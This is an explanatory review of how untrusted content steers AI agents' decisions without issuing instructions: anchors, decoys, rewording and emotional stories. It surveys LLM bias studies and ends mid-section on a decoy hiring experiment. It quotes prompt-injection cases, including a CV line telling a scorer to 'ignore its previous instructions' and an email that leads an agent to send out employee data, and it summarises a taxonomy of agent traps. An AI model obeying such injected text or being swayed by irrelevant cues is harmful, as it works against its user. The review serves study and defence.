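# Steering AI agents' decisions with content that contains no instructions

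## What it means to steer an agent without giving it instructions

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT) that takes actions for a user, such as browsing, buying or filing. It reads a lot of untrusted content, which is text that neither its user nor its operator wrote, such as product pages, emails, CVs and reports. Security researchers have mostly worried about prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in untrusted content so that the agent follows them. Framing content is untrusted content that shifts a decision without containing any instruction, so a filter that searches for commands would miss it. It may be an irrelevant number, an inferior extra option, a change of wording or a moving story.

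### From a task to a choice

An agent works in a loop. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as perceiving, planning and acting. The agent takes in a screen, as an image or as the page's underlying structure, plans some steps, moves between elements and clicks on its final choice. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, which runs agents in a mock online shop. The user gives the task in ordinary language. At each step, the model receives the part of the page now in view, writes out its reasoning and a short note for later, and picks one of nine actions, such as clicking, scrolling or filling in a field. It then receives a new view of the page, and the cycle repeats until the agent puts a product in the cart or has taken ten actions.

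What the model reads can stay in its working text and affect later steps. *Persuasion Propagation (2026)* lists the sources of that text, which include the user's first request and later clarifications, email, calendars, chat services, webpages and the output of tools. In the paper's example, an agent reads a claim early in a session that individuals should look after their own online privacy without heavy government rules. Its later task concerns medical evidence on diabetes. The claim contains no instruction about diabetes or how to do research, but it is still in the working text when the agent starts that task.

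The model does not separate this material by author. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far and does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. In his example, a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may treat it as an instruction. Perfectly separating instructions from data would stop that candidate, but it would do much less about a CV whose wording sways the score, because the system has to read the CV to score it.

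### Two laptop suppliers

Suppose an office manager asks an AI purchasing agent to buy 40 laptops from whichever of two suppliers offers better value. Alder sells a laptop at $940 with a 14-hour battery. Birch sells one at $900 with an 11-hour battery. The warranties are the same, so the decision depends on whether three more hours of battery life are worth an extra $40 per laptop. Alder writes its own product page, and the agent will read it.

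If Alder adds a line telling AI assistants to disregard other suppliers and order from this page, that line is a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar case in which a user asks for help finding an apartment, and one listing contains an injection meant to make the agent pick that apartment regardless of the user's stated preferences.

Alder can also leave instructions out altogether and try one of four things.

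| Kind of framing content | What Alder puts on its page | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor: a number that pulls a later estimate towards itself | Its street address, 2400 Mill Road, just above the box where buyers enter an offer | What a fair price would be |
| Decoy: an option worse than one rival in every respect but not worse than the other | A second Alder laptop at $990 with a 12-hour battery | The $940 and $900 laptops |
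| Changed wording | "97 in 100 need no repair in the first year" in place of "3 in 100 need a repair" | The repair rate |
| Emotional material | The story of a flood that destroyed the founder's first workshop | Price, battery and warranty |

The $990 laptop is a decoy. It costs more than Alder's $940 laptop and has a shorter battery life, so no sensible buyer would want it, although its battery does last longer than Birch's. It is included only to make the $940 laptop look good by comparison.

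*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) classifies attacks by whether they come directly from the person typing or indirectly through a document the agent retrieves, and by whether they work through instructions or data. Indirect prompt injection is an indirect attack that works through instructions. Schlichtkrull calls indirect attacks through data "attacks by content". Two pages selling airline tickets for £100 show the difference. One adds that the reader should ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other offers to refund 90% of the price after three days, which contains no command but would win the sale just as well.

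The line between steering an agent and instructing it is not always clear. One of the test phrases in ABxLab reads "This product is available only for the next hour—Buy now!", and "buy now" is grammatically an instruction. People read it as advertising, and presumably most models do too. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker wins trust with a plausible story. Its example is an email about a company restructuring that, among ordinary office tasks, directs the assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside system. However persuasive the email is, it is still a prompt injection, because the attack depends on the agent carrying out a request from someone with no authority to make it.

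### Evidence, irrelevance and lies

Now suppose Alder's page includes the sentence "chosen by over 10,000 customers". This is a cue, a short piece of content attached to one option, and an agent that reads it may well lean towards Alder. If the sentence is true, that isn't obviously a mistake. Many buyers choosing a laptop is weak evidence that the laptop is decent, and an agent that ignored such evidence would serve its user worse. Schlichtkrull argues that being open to persuasion is a feature, and that the difficulty is working out what not to be persuaded by.

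Probability theory makes the difference exact. Take the odds that Alder is the better supplier before reading a sentence. The odds afterwards should be

odds after = odds before × P(sentence, if Alder is better) / P(sentence, if Alder is worse).

If better suppliers are twice as likely as worse ones to have 10,000 customers, the fraction is 2, and even odds should become two to one. The street number 2400 is equally likely whether Alder is better or worse, so the fraction is 1 and the odds should not change. Mentioning the flood should not change the odds either, unless the user has mentioned wanting to support small firms. Restating a repair rate that the page would have given anyway should also leave the odds unchanged.

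When an unrelated number moves an agent's decision, the agent has made an error, and an observer can tell this without knowing what the user values or what the right answer was. The observer can't do this with an informative cue, because the cue should move the decision somewhat. How much it should do so depends on how well popularity tracks quality in that market and how readily a poor supplier would make the same claim. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) builds its study of shopping agents around this distinction. It tests informative cues, such as endorsements and customer counts, alongside rewordings that keep the numerical information the same, such as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Only the rewordings isolate the effect of presentation. For the informative cues, the paper measures the combined effect of information and presentation,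 which it says does not by itself show an irrational bias.

Not every study separates persuasion from information that should affect the decision. Cherep and colleagues conclude from ABxLab that agents are "strongly biased choosers", but the ten phrases they tested include terms of the deal, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", free shipping and "cannot be returned—Final sale". An agent that prefers two items for the price of one is choosing sensibly, so an average over all ten phrases combines sensible choices with susceptibility to persuasion.

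False statements are a separate problem. If the airline-ticket page lies about its 90% refund, an agent that buys there has reasoned well from a false premise. The same is true of an agent that relies on a forged record, such as an invented safety certificate slipped into a company's document store. The remedy in both cases is to check the claim, by looking for the refund policy elsewhere or asking the certifying body. Checking does little against Alder's page, where the address, the decoy's price, the repair rate and the flood may all be true. Schlichtkrull's category is therefore broader than framing content because it includes plain lying, but also narrower because he considers getting the agent to believe something false the key to an attack by content.

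### Who can place such content

A seller controls the wording of its own listings, while the platform that hosts them controls their order and which option is preselected. Buecheler and colleagues treat option order as a separate channel because a seller cannot move itself to first place by changing its wording. Halimeh and colleagues likewise study preselected defaults as nudges, features of how options are presented that shift choices without removing any option. Human shoppers have encountered these for years, and a site may have added them long before any agent visited. A job applicant writes the CV that a screening agent will score, and other people write the contracts, grant proposals and scientific manuscripts that reviewing agents will judge. All of these parties have a stake in the decision, and most, unlike an intruder, have a legitimate reason to write the text.

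Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two further sources, and confirmed 15,387 prompt injections. Site operators had placed 78.4% of them. Another 20.1% were in material that third parties had put on someone else's platform, such as job postings and marketplace listings, and 1.4% were in user comments. Many were meant to keep AI systems from copying a site or to expose automated visitors, rather than to sway a choice. But 1,040 promoted a product or other content and 48 promoted a job candidate, so sellers and applicants are already writing for AI systems.

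Khodayari and colleagues also found that 99% of the injections were written to replace the model's task outright, and concluded that injections don't usually work by subtle persuasion. That is a fair description of their collection, but it can't show how common framing content is, because they found their cases by searching for 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions". That search would never have found a page like Alder's.

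### The classification in "AI Agent Traps"

The most systematic attempt so far to place framing content among other threats comes from Google DeepMind. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps* (2026), define a trap as content that someone has engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent, and they sort traps by the part of the agent they target:

- content injection traps target perception, for instance through commands in invisible page code;
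- semantic manipulation traps target reasoning;
- cognitive state traps target memory and learning;
- behavioural control traps target action, through explicit commands;
- systemic traps target the joint behaviour of many agents;
- human-in-the-loop traps target the person supervising the agent.

The paper lists framing content under semantic manipulation, in the entry "Biased Phrasing, Framing & Contextual Priming". It describes semantic manipulation as corrupting reasoning "without issuing overt commands". An attacker fills the source text with emotional or authoritative language, which makes a model statistically more likely to reproduce the slant when asked to summarise or weigh that text. The paper's example is the phrase "the industry-standard solution", which sounds like a neutral description but acts as praise. The paper classifies planted false records separately from slanted wording,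 under cognitive state traps, where the entry on knowledge poisoning covers fabricated statements in the document collections that agents search.

Semantic manipulation doesn't fully match steering without instructions, for two reasons. First, it includes "oversight and critic evasion", where an attacker wraps malicious instructions in a harmless-looking frame such as a security exercise. Second, it is classed as a trap, which requires an adversary. Cherep and colleagues say their own test phrases are designed to influence an agent, not to attack it. Most "best seller" badges would also fit that description, though an attacker could use the same text.

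Franklin has said on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. For biased phrasing, the paper mostly cites laboratory work on bias, such as models whose judgments follow an arbitrary first number, or shopping agents that fill less nutritious grocery baskets after reading traumatic stories. These experiments show that content can bias a model's decisions, but not whether an outsider who controls one page and can't see the agent could do this reliably.

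### How researchers measure a shift

The basic method is a randomised experiment. A researcher prepares versions of a page that differ only in the content under test, randomly assigns each run of the agent to one, and compares how often the agent chooses a given option. Halimeh and colleagues assigned 3,600 agents to a plain shop or to a shop with one of two nudges. ABxLab uses three versions of every choice, one with no added phrase, one with the phrase on the first product, and one with it on the second. With 50 product pairs and ten phrases, that makes 1,500 set-ups for each model.

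The result is a difference in percentage points. If the agent picks Alder in 52 of 100 runs with the plain page and in 67 of 100 with the flood story, the effect is 15 points. The same change is a 29% increase in relative terms, which sounds larger. Chance alone could account for much of that difference. With 100 runs per version, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 2 to 28 points, which is one reason these studies use tens of thousands of trials. When the agent gives a number instead of a choice, such as an offer price, researchers often use the anchoring index, which is the change in the answer divided by the gap between a high and a low anchor.

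The order in which products appear can distort the comparison. In tests by Buecheler and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose whichever product came first in 56.3% of trials, and a small Llama model did so in about 97%. If the product with the cue comes first in half the trials, an agent that always takes the first option will choose it exactly half the time. The agent will seem indifferent to the cue even though it has hardly compared the products. Buecheler and colleagues therefore put the cue on each product equally often, show the cued product first in exactly half the trials, and also analyze the results for each position separately.

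The 113,472 trials used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, so the figures are precise about how the tested AI models treat those products but much less precise about shopping in general.

A large shift in an agent's choices can also do the user little harm. When two products were otherwise identical, GPT-4o chose the one with an extra neutral sentence in its description nearly every time, about 50 percentage points above an even split. The preference disappeared once that product cost about 2% more. The sentence had only broken a tie, which left the buyer no worse off.

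## Experiments with irrelevant numbers

Alder's street number has no bearing on what a laptop is worth, so any effect it has on an agent's offer is an error. Psychologists have tested how irrelevant numbers affect people since the 1970s, and researchers who test language models have mostly borrowed their experimental designs.

### Wheels, dice and restaurant names

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) gives the median estimates as 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for people who saw 65.

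Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and a pair of dice loaded to total 3 or 9. Participants first considered whether the sentence should be longer or shorter than that many months, then chose a sentence. Their sentences averaged about five months after a 3 and about eight after a 9, even though they had rolled the dice themselves.

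Anchoring has held up well in large replications. The first Many Labs project, which repeated 13 psychology findings with more than 6,000 participants in 2014, included four anchoring questions, and all four effects were larger than in the original research. But those anchors gave participants information that they could reasonably use in their estimates. For example, the researchers told participants either that the distance from San Francisco to New York was more than 1,500 miles or that it was less than 6,000 miles.

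The evidence is weaker for numbers that merely happen to be nearby. A 2008 study reported that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. When Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo ran similar experiments in 2020, they found little evidence of this effect. Alder's street number is more like the restaurant's name than like Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, because nobody asks the agent to compare a laptop's price with 2400.

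Comparing an object with the anchor seems to matter a good deal in people. One theory holds that an anchor briefly distorts the scale on which a person judges, so thinking about another value on the same scale should remove the effect. In *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021), participants compared thirteen random anchors with thirteen different objects before estimating. Each anchor still influenced the estimate for its own object, which is hard to reconcile with that theory. A rival theory holds that comparing an object with a number brings to mind facts that fit the number, and those facts influence the estimate.

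### The anchoring index

The formula for the anchoring index uses average estimates:

anchoring index = (mean estimate after the high anchor − mean estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

The index is 0 if the anchor made no difference and 1 if estimates moved as far as the anchors did. Tversky and Kahneman's figures, which are medians rather than means, give (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. The dice experiment's figures give roughly (8 − 5) / (9 − 3) = 0.5. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual human range as 0.4 to 0.6.

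The index can mislead when the anchors are far apart. Suppose a purchasing agent offers Alder $900 per laptop on average when the address is 400 Mill Road and $930 when it is 2400 Mill Road. The index is only 30/2,000, or 0.015, which suggests that the address has almost no effect, but the extra $30 per laptop costs the buyer $1,200 on an order of 40.

### SynAnchors

Huang and colleagues built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions, by having a language model draft questions, which they then checked and filtered by hand. They looked for questions that models were unlikely to know the answers to. Sixty of the questions follow the wheel-of-fortune format. In one of them, the researchers ask a model whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, then ask for a figure. The other 40 have no comparison and instead begin with an unrelated number, as in "The slot machine stopped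 on 114", followed by a question about the weight of a pelican.

The team asked 11 models each question 100 times per condition. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and chance would produce such a difference less than one time in 20. For stray numbers, the result had to pass the same statistical test and the answer had to change by more than 20% on average. The last two models below are reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

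| Model | Comparison questions anchored | Stray-number questions anchored | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

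Irrelevant numbers shifted the better models' answers much less often than comparisons did. That fits the human evidence, although the two columns use different thresholds and so aren't strictly comparable. The comparison column also mixes error with reasonable inference. Someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords implies that 2,500 is plausible, but a number from a slot machine is not evidence about the answer.

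Some of the gap between small and large models may come from how Huang and colleagues measured it. For irrelevant numbers, they averaged the size of the difference between paired answers given with and without the anchor, ignoring its direction. A model whose answers vary a lot between runs will show large differences even if the number has no effect, so it passes the 20% threshold easily. The statistical test helps rule out pure noise, but it doesn't check that answers moved towards the anchor. The smallest model also failed to give usable answers to most of the questions. Its percentages imply that only 38 of the 100 counted.

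Huang and colleagues then tried several fixes on two small models. The table gives the share of questions still anchored.

| Fix | Llama-3.1-8B, comparison | Llama-3.1-8B, stray number | Qwen2.5-7B, comparison | Qwen2.5-7B, stray number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Supply background knowledge | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
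| Let the model revise its answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Train the model further on its own unanchored answers | 38.3% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 27.5% |
| Choose words by contrasting early and final stages of processing (two versions) | 36.7–38.3% | 38.9% | 40.0–43.3% | 35.0% |
| Have the model set a standard for its answer first, then rethink | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

Setting a standard first worked best on comparison questions, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that explicit reasoning helps. With irrelevant numbers, however, it raised the share of anchored questions in both models. Only further training lowered that share in both, by 4 and 7.5 points. Each figure is based on 40 questions or fewer, so these gains amount to a handful of questions. Several fixes seem to have done harm, and the simplest, telling the model to be careful, did not help in any of the tests.

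### Scoring every possible answer

An anchor can change how likely a model is to give each answer without changing the answer it finally gives. To detect this, Valencia-Clavijo took six small, older open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, and computed the probability each assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, rather than sampling answers. Averaging the answers, weighted by their probabilities, gives an expected estimate that can be compared between anchors.

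The main results leave out the African-countries question because it may appear in the models' training data. They use five similar questions instead, such as what share of UN members are Asian or what share are French-speaking. The models answered each question with the original anchors of 10 and 65, and again with another pair 55 points apart. Higher anchors mostly raised the expected estimate with both pairs. With the original pair, the median shift across the six models was 7.17 percentage points (an index of about 0.13), compared with 20 points for Tversky and Kahneman's participants. Results varied widely by model and question, and Llama-2-7B's estimates sometimes fell when the anchor was higher.

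Valencia-Clavijo also used attribution, which divides responsibility for an output among parts of the input, to measure how much the anchor itself contributed to these probabilities. The prompt had four parts: the scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate, and the anchor. These allow 16 combinations, few enough to test them all. The anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure from the theory of voting power, is the average change in an answer's log-probability from adding the anchor to each of the eight combinations of the other parts.

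The attribution results often disagreed with the shifts in the estimates. GPT-Neo-125M's estimates usually rose after a high anchor, yet the high anchor's average contribution was smaller than the low anchor's. The study averages the contribution over all 101 possible answers with equal weight, so an anchor could shift probability from small answers to large ones without changing that average. The attribution results are therefore only weak evidence against the shifts in the estimates. The bigger limitation is that nobody would now choose any of the tested models to run a purchasing agent.

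### When the number might be informative

Negotiation is closer to what a purchasing agent does. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), Takenami, Huang and colleagues had one model sell and another buy under three conditions. In the baseline, neither received any instruction about anchoring. In the second, the researchers told the seller to use the anchoring effect, and in the third, they also told the buyer that the seller was doing so. The seller chose its own anchor, whereas earlier work had set the anchor at a fixed multiple of the seller's target price. Most negotiations paired a model with a copy of itself. To study reasoning, the researchers kept the same seller and changed the buyer, and found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring.

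An opening price, unlike a spin of a wheel, carries some information about what the seller will accept, so a buyer with no other evidence has some reason to heed it. A seller instructed to anchor may also argue differently throughout the conversation, so the first number may not be the only cause of a change in the final price. These experiments are good evidence about how model buyers fare against a seller who tries to anchor them, but weaker evidence about the effect of irrelevant numbers.

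*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, a small pricing experiment, shows that the effect of an anchor can depend heavily on the model. It ran five models 20 times under each of two anchoring conditions, for 200 queries in total. The anchoring index was 13.12% for GPT-4o and 5.67% for GPT-4.5. The other three models each gave the same answer in all 40 runs. They may be immune to anchoring, or they may have settled on one obvious price for this scenario, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to a harder question.

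*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports that AnchorBench, a benchmark Borjigin and colleagues published in 2026, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several ways a number can enter a prompt. This helps distinguish error from reasonable use of evidence. A model whose estimates shift equally for both kinds of anchor isn't weighing the source, but one whose estimates shift only for plausible anchors may be behaving sensibly.

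Jhang applied the same idea to models from late 2026, using 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. Each anchor was the true answer either multiplied or divided by 1.5. In one condition, the prompt described the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. In another, the prompt attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source". A model should ignore the random number but give the reference some weight, unless it can answer correctly without it.

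To compare questions about very different quantities, Jhang calculated the index from the logarithms of the estimates and anchors. If the true figure is 600, the anchors are 400 and 900. A model that answers 480 after the low anchor and 720 after the high one has an index of ln(720/480) / ln(900/400), which is 0.5.

With random numbers, Qwen3-8B, a small open model running without its reasoning mode, had an index of about 0.95, meaning it nearly adopted whatever number the generator produced. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an index of about 0.04, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also had small indexes. Jhang could not show that the index was above zero for Sonnet or gpt-oss. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen's index but raised that of gpt-oss.

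GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash were not tested this way, because a trial run suggested that they knew too many of the answers. This problem makes current models hard to test. If a model knows the boiling point of water, an irrelevant number won't change its answer, but one might still change the price it puts on a used forklift.

### Confidence and the number of options

Owusu and Feldman found in *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models* (2026) that confidently wrong models can resist anchors, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Resistance to an anchor is therefore poor evidence that a model's original answer was right.

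It is reasonable for an unsure model to shift its estimate further when the evidence is informative. A buyer with no idea of a fair price, for example, should learn more from a reference price than an expert does. But a slot machine's number is irrelevant and should not move even a very uncertain model. Being swayed by such numbers is a problem in practice because people ask agents for help with prices and scores that nobody knows for sure.

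The same pair and a third researcher then tested how models pick from a list. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) took 100 questions from a collection of human anchoring studies and gave each one nine possible answers, including the correct figure and both anchors. Before each question, they placed a slot-machine sentence containing one of the anchors. The control version replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length, to separate the number's effect from that of the surrounding sentence. The team shuffled the options so that a model's preference for certain letters or positions would not distort the result.

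The four models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A base model is trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model is then trained further to follow requests. In all four, low anchors lowered the expected answer and high anchors raised it. For the instruction-tuned Qwen, the shifts were 14% and 20% of the range of options. Because the options span the gap between the anchors, the sum of these shifts, 0.34, is roughly comparable to an anchoring index. The same sum for the instruction-tuned Llama is about 0.09.

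The results depended heavily on the number of options. With nine, the instruction-tuned Qwen moved in both expected directions on 66% of questions. With two, it did so on only 2%, and a low anchor raised its answer on average. The base Llama was much steadier, at 85% and 87% respectively. Owusu and colleagues used nine options because they consider short lists an unstable way to measure anchoring. But an agent choosing between two suppliers does face a short list. These results give little reason to expect an irrelevant number to favour one supplier over the other, even in a model that the number would sway when making an offer.

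### What happens inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The numbers that pass between these parts are called activations, and researchers can read and change them in any model they can run themselves.

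Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find where the anchor has its effect. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a clean prompt and saved its activations, then ran it on a corrupted version of the prompt. They then reran the corrupted prompt, restoring one saved activation at a time. An activation mattered if restoring it brought back much of the original answer.

On ten questions that had anchored the model, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle of the model's 32 layers. They generally mattered no more than the words naming the question's subject. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, in the sense that it happens while the model is still assembling the basic meaning of the text.

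That conclusion goes a little further than the method supports. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to the place where the model will write its answer. Once that has happened, restoring the activation at the original token changes nothing, so most words in a prompt would probably look shallow by this test. The result shows roughly when information about the number is copied from its original position, but it doesn't follow that the model could easily discard the number later or that a shallow effect is weak.

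Owusu and colleagues followed the connections instead. Circuit localisation treats the model as a network of parts joined by connections and looks for a small subset, a circuit, that accounts for a behaviour. The behaviour here was the contest between the correct option and the anchor's option, which they measured as

m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option,

where the scores are the model's raw outputs before it turns them into probabilities. An anchor that works lowers m. Testing every connection by patching would take too long, so the team estimated each one's effect from how sensitive m is to small changes there, and ranked them.

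They then tested the highest-ranked connections by keeping them as they were in the control run, giving everything else its values from the anchored run, and measuring how much of the lost m this restored. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, circuits made of connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is best, while circuits made of whole parts scored between 0.60 and 0.71. Anchoring in these models therefore seems to depend on particular connections between parts, so looking for a single biased part to remove would probably fail.

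Low and high anchors mostly acted through the same connections in the model. When the researchers kept the top 5% of connections for each, about two thirds were common to both, and a circuit found with low anchors worked almost as well on high ones. Circuits transferred less well between base and instruction-tuned models. With low anchors, the base Qwen model's own top 5% recovered 92% of the effect, but the top 5% from its instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. A developer who found a way to block anchoring inside a model would have to recheck it after each round of further training.

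The depth of the effect also varied by model. In Llama, the important connections started in earlier layers, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result for a Llama model. In Qwen, they were concentrated in the middle and later layers, so anchoring isn't shallow in every model. The measure m also tracks anchoring better in some models than in others. In the instruction-tuned Llama, changes in m after high anchors correlated at only 0.18 with changes in the expected answer, so a circuit that explains m in that model may explain little of the anchoring.

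### Larger models and reasoning models

Findings differ on whether anchors affect more capable models less. Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and the least in reasoning models, and Takenami and colleagues likewise found that reasoning helped buyers. But Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when the models were told to reason step by step or ignore the anchor.

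The evidence in SynAnchors that reasoning reduces anchoring is weaker than the ranking suggests. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, was anchored on 22 of 60 comparison questions, against 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 20 for Qwen3-235B. On questions with stray numbers, the counts were 5, 6 and 2, respectively. Different results on a few questions would change the order. The models also differ in size, maker and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The gap between these three models and the smallest ones is much larger, though part of it may reflect noisy answers.

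Several differences in design could explain the conflict. Lou and Sun used facts and expert opinions as anchors, according to Huang and colleagues. A stronger model may be better at recognising an expert's opinion as evidence, and would then have a good reason to move its answer further. It has no such reason when the number comes from a slot machine. Jhang's near-zero index for gpt-oss-120b came from about the easiest version of the task, because the prompt described the numbers as random, which a seller's page would not do.

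"Reasoning" also refers to two different things in these studies. DeepSeek-R1 learned in training to work through a problem at length, while Lou and Sun asked ordinary models to think step by step. Huang and colleagues told every model to answer concisely, which left ordinary models little room to work anything out. They also found fewer mentions of the anchor in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on questions where it resisted the anchor. They suggest that other information dilutes the anchor as the model reasons, but it is just as possible that the model mentioned the number less because it had already dismissed it.

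Knowledge is probably the largest confound. Larger and newer models know more facts, and every study here except the negotiation and pricing experiments relies mainly on questions with factual answers. A fair test would ask small and large models to estimate quantities they are equally unsure about, and would label the anchors the same way for both. One such quantity is the price of a product that no model has seen before, which is also closer to a purchasing agent's work than factual questions are.

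## Experiments with an inferior extra option

The experiments on irrelevant numbers give little reason to think that such a number would lead an agent to choose Alder over another supplier. A decoy, like Alder's $990 laptop, is meant to influence a choice between two suppliers.

### How a decoy works

Take two products that differ in quality and price, and add a third.

| Option | Quality | Price |
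|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 40 |
| Decoy | 85 | 65 |

Choosing between A and B means deciding whether 20 more points of quality are worth paying 20 more, and sensible buyers may disagree. The decoy is worse than A on both price and quality. It costs more than B but has higher quality. Researchers call A the target, B the competitor, and any resulting shift towards A the decoy effect or the attraction effect.

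Suppose that 50 of 100 buyers choose A when only A and B are on sale. The seller adds the decoy, and now 58 choose A, 40 choose B and 2 choose the decoy. This breaks a principle called regularity, which says that adding an option should never raise the probability of choosing an existing one:

P(A, from A, B and the decoy) ≤ P(A, from A and B).

*Associative Networks in Decision Making*, a 2026 theory paper, points out that the random utility model, a standard model of choice in economics, always satisfies regularity. In that model, a buyer's valuations can vary between occasions, but the buyer always chooses the option they value most at the time. The buyer may therefore sometimes choose a new option instead of A or B, but adding it can't make them choose A on an occasion when they preferred B.

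Under a stricter principle, independence of irrelevant alternatives, a third option should leave the odds between A and B unchanged. If the 100 buyers had split 48, 40 and 12, regularity would hold, because A lost share, but the odds of A against B would have risen from 1 to 1.2. The shift need not be a mistake, since a new option that closely resembles B will take more buyers from B than from A.

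Even violating regularity can be sensible if the extra option is informative. A buyer who learns that other makers charge $990 for a laptop with a 12-hour battery could reasonably conclude that $940 for one with 14 hours is a bargain. Alder's own $990 laptop is much weaker evidence, because Alder set its price.

### The human record

Huber, Payne and Puto first documented the effect in 1982 by comparing people's choices between two products before and after adding a decoy. According to *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024), others have since reported it in choices between public policies and between gambles, and even in frogs.

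In 2014, Frederick, Lee and Baskin and, separately, Yang and Lynn had trouble reproducing the decoy effect. They found it only in stylised laboratory tasks that described the options with numbers rather than pictures. Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year, and Valkanova and Yordanov argue that the effect is reliable as long as experimenters keep the main features of the original design. These positions are compatible if the effect is real but occurs only under narrow conditions. A shopping agent often works under those conditions, since it reads prices and specifications as text. The failures to find the effect with realistic products are therefore weaker evidence that agents resist it than that people do.

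Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the effect in 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They measured quality by ratings from the wine app Vivino, and inferred which wines were available to each customer from what other people bought in the same store that day. They picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings. When one of the pair beat the average of the other wines on both price and rating, customers favoured it, but only by roughly 1%. The effect was much weaker among frequent wine buyers, perhaps because they already knew what they liked.

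The analysis counted only purchases of the two wines in a pair, so it tests independence rather than regularity. It also leaves out wines that nobody bought, which are the purest decoys, so the true effect could be somewhat larger. However, an experiment on a flight-comparison site added a dominated itinerary to the recommended flights and found no general effect in more than 140,000 search sessions.

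*Decoy offers and consumer choice*, an experiment by the UK consumer organisation Which? with 4,036 broadband customers, reports a much higher figure. Participants first chose between pairs of packages until they had settled on a favourite. They then chose again, with a decoy added, between that favourite and a faster, more expensive package that most of them had already turned down. Overall, 17% switched to a more expensive package. The decoy worked better with three options than with five, and better when it was plainly inferior than when it was £1 cheaper and much slower. But no group made the second choice without a decoy, so some of the 17% may have changed their minds for other reasons.

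### Hiring by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Valkanova and Yordanov ran the most detailed decoy experiment on language models, using two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. They told each model to act as a fair recruiter and hire one person for a job with two equally important qualifications. These were the candidates for a nursing job.

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
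|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

Each prompt listed either the first two candidates or all three and required a single-letter answer. Both models were strongly biased toward certain letters and positions, so the researchers averaged over every order of the candidates. They read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and sampled GPT-4's answer 100 times per order.

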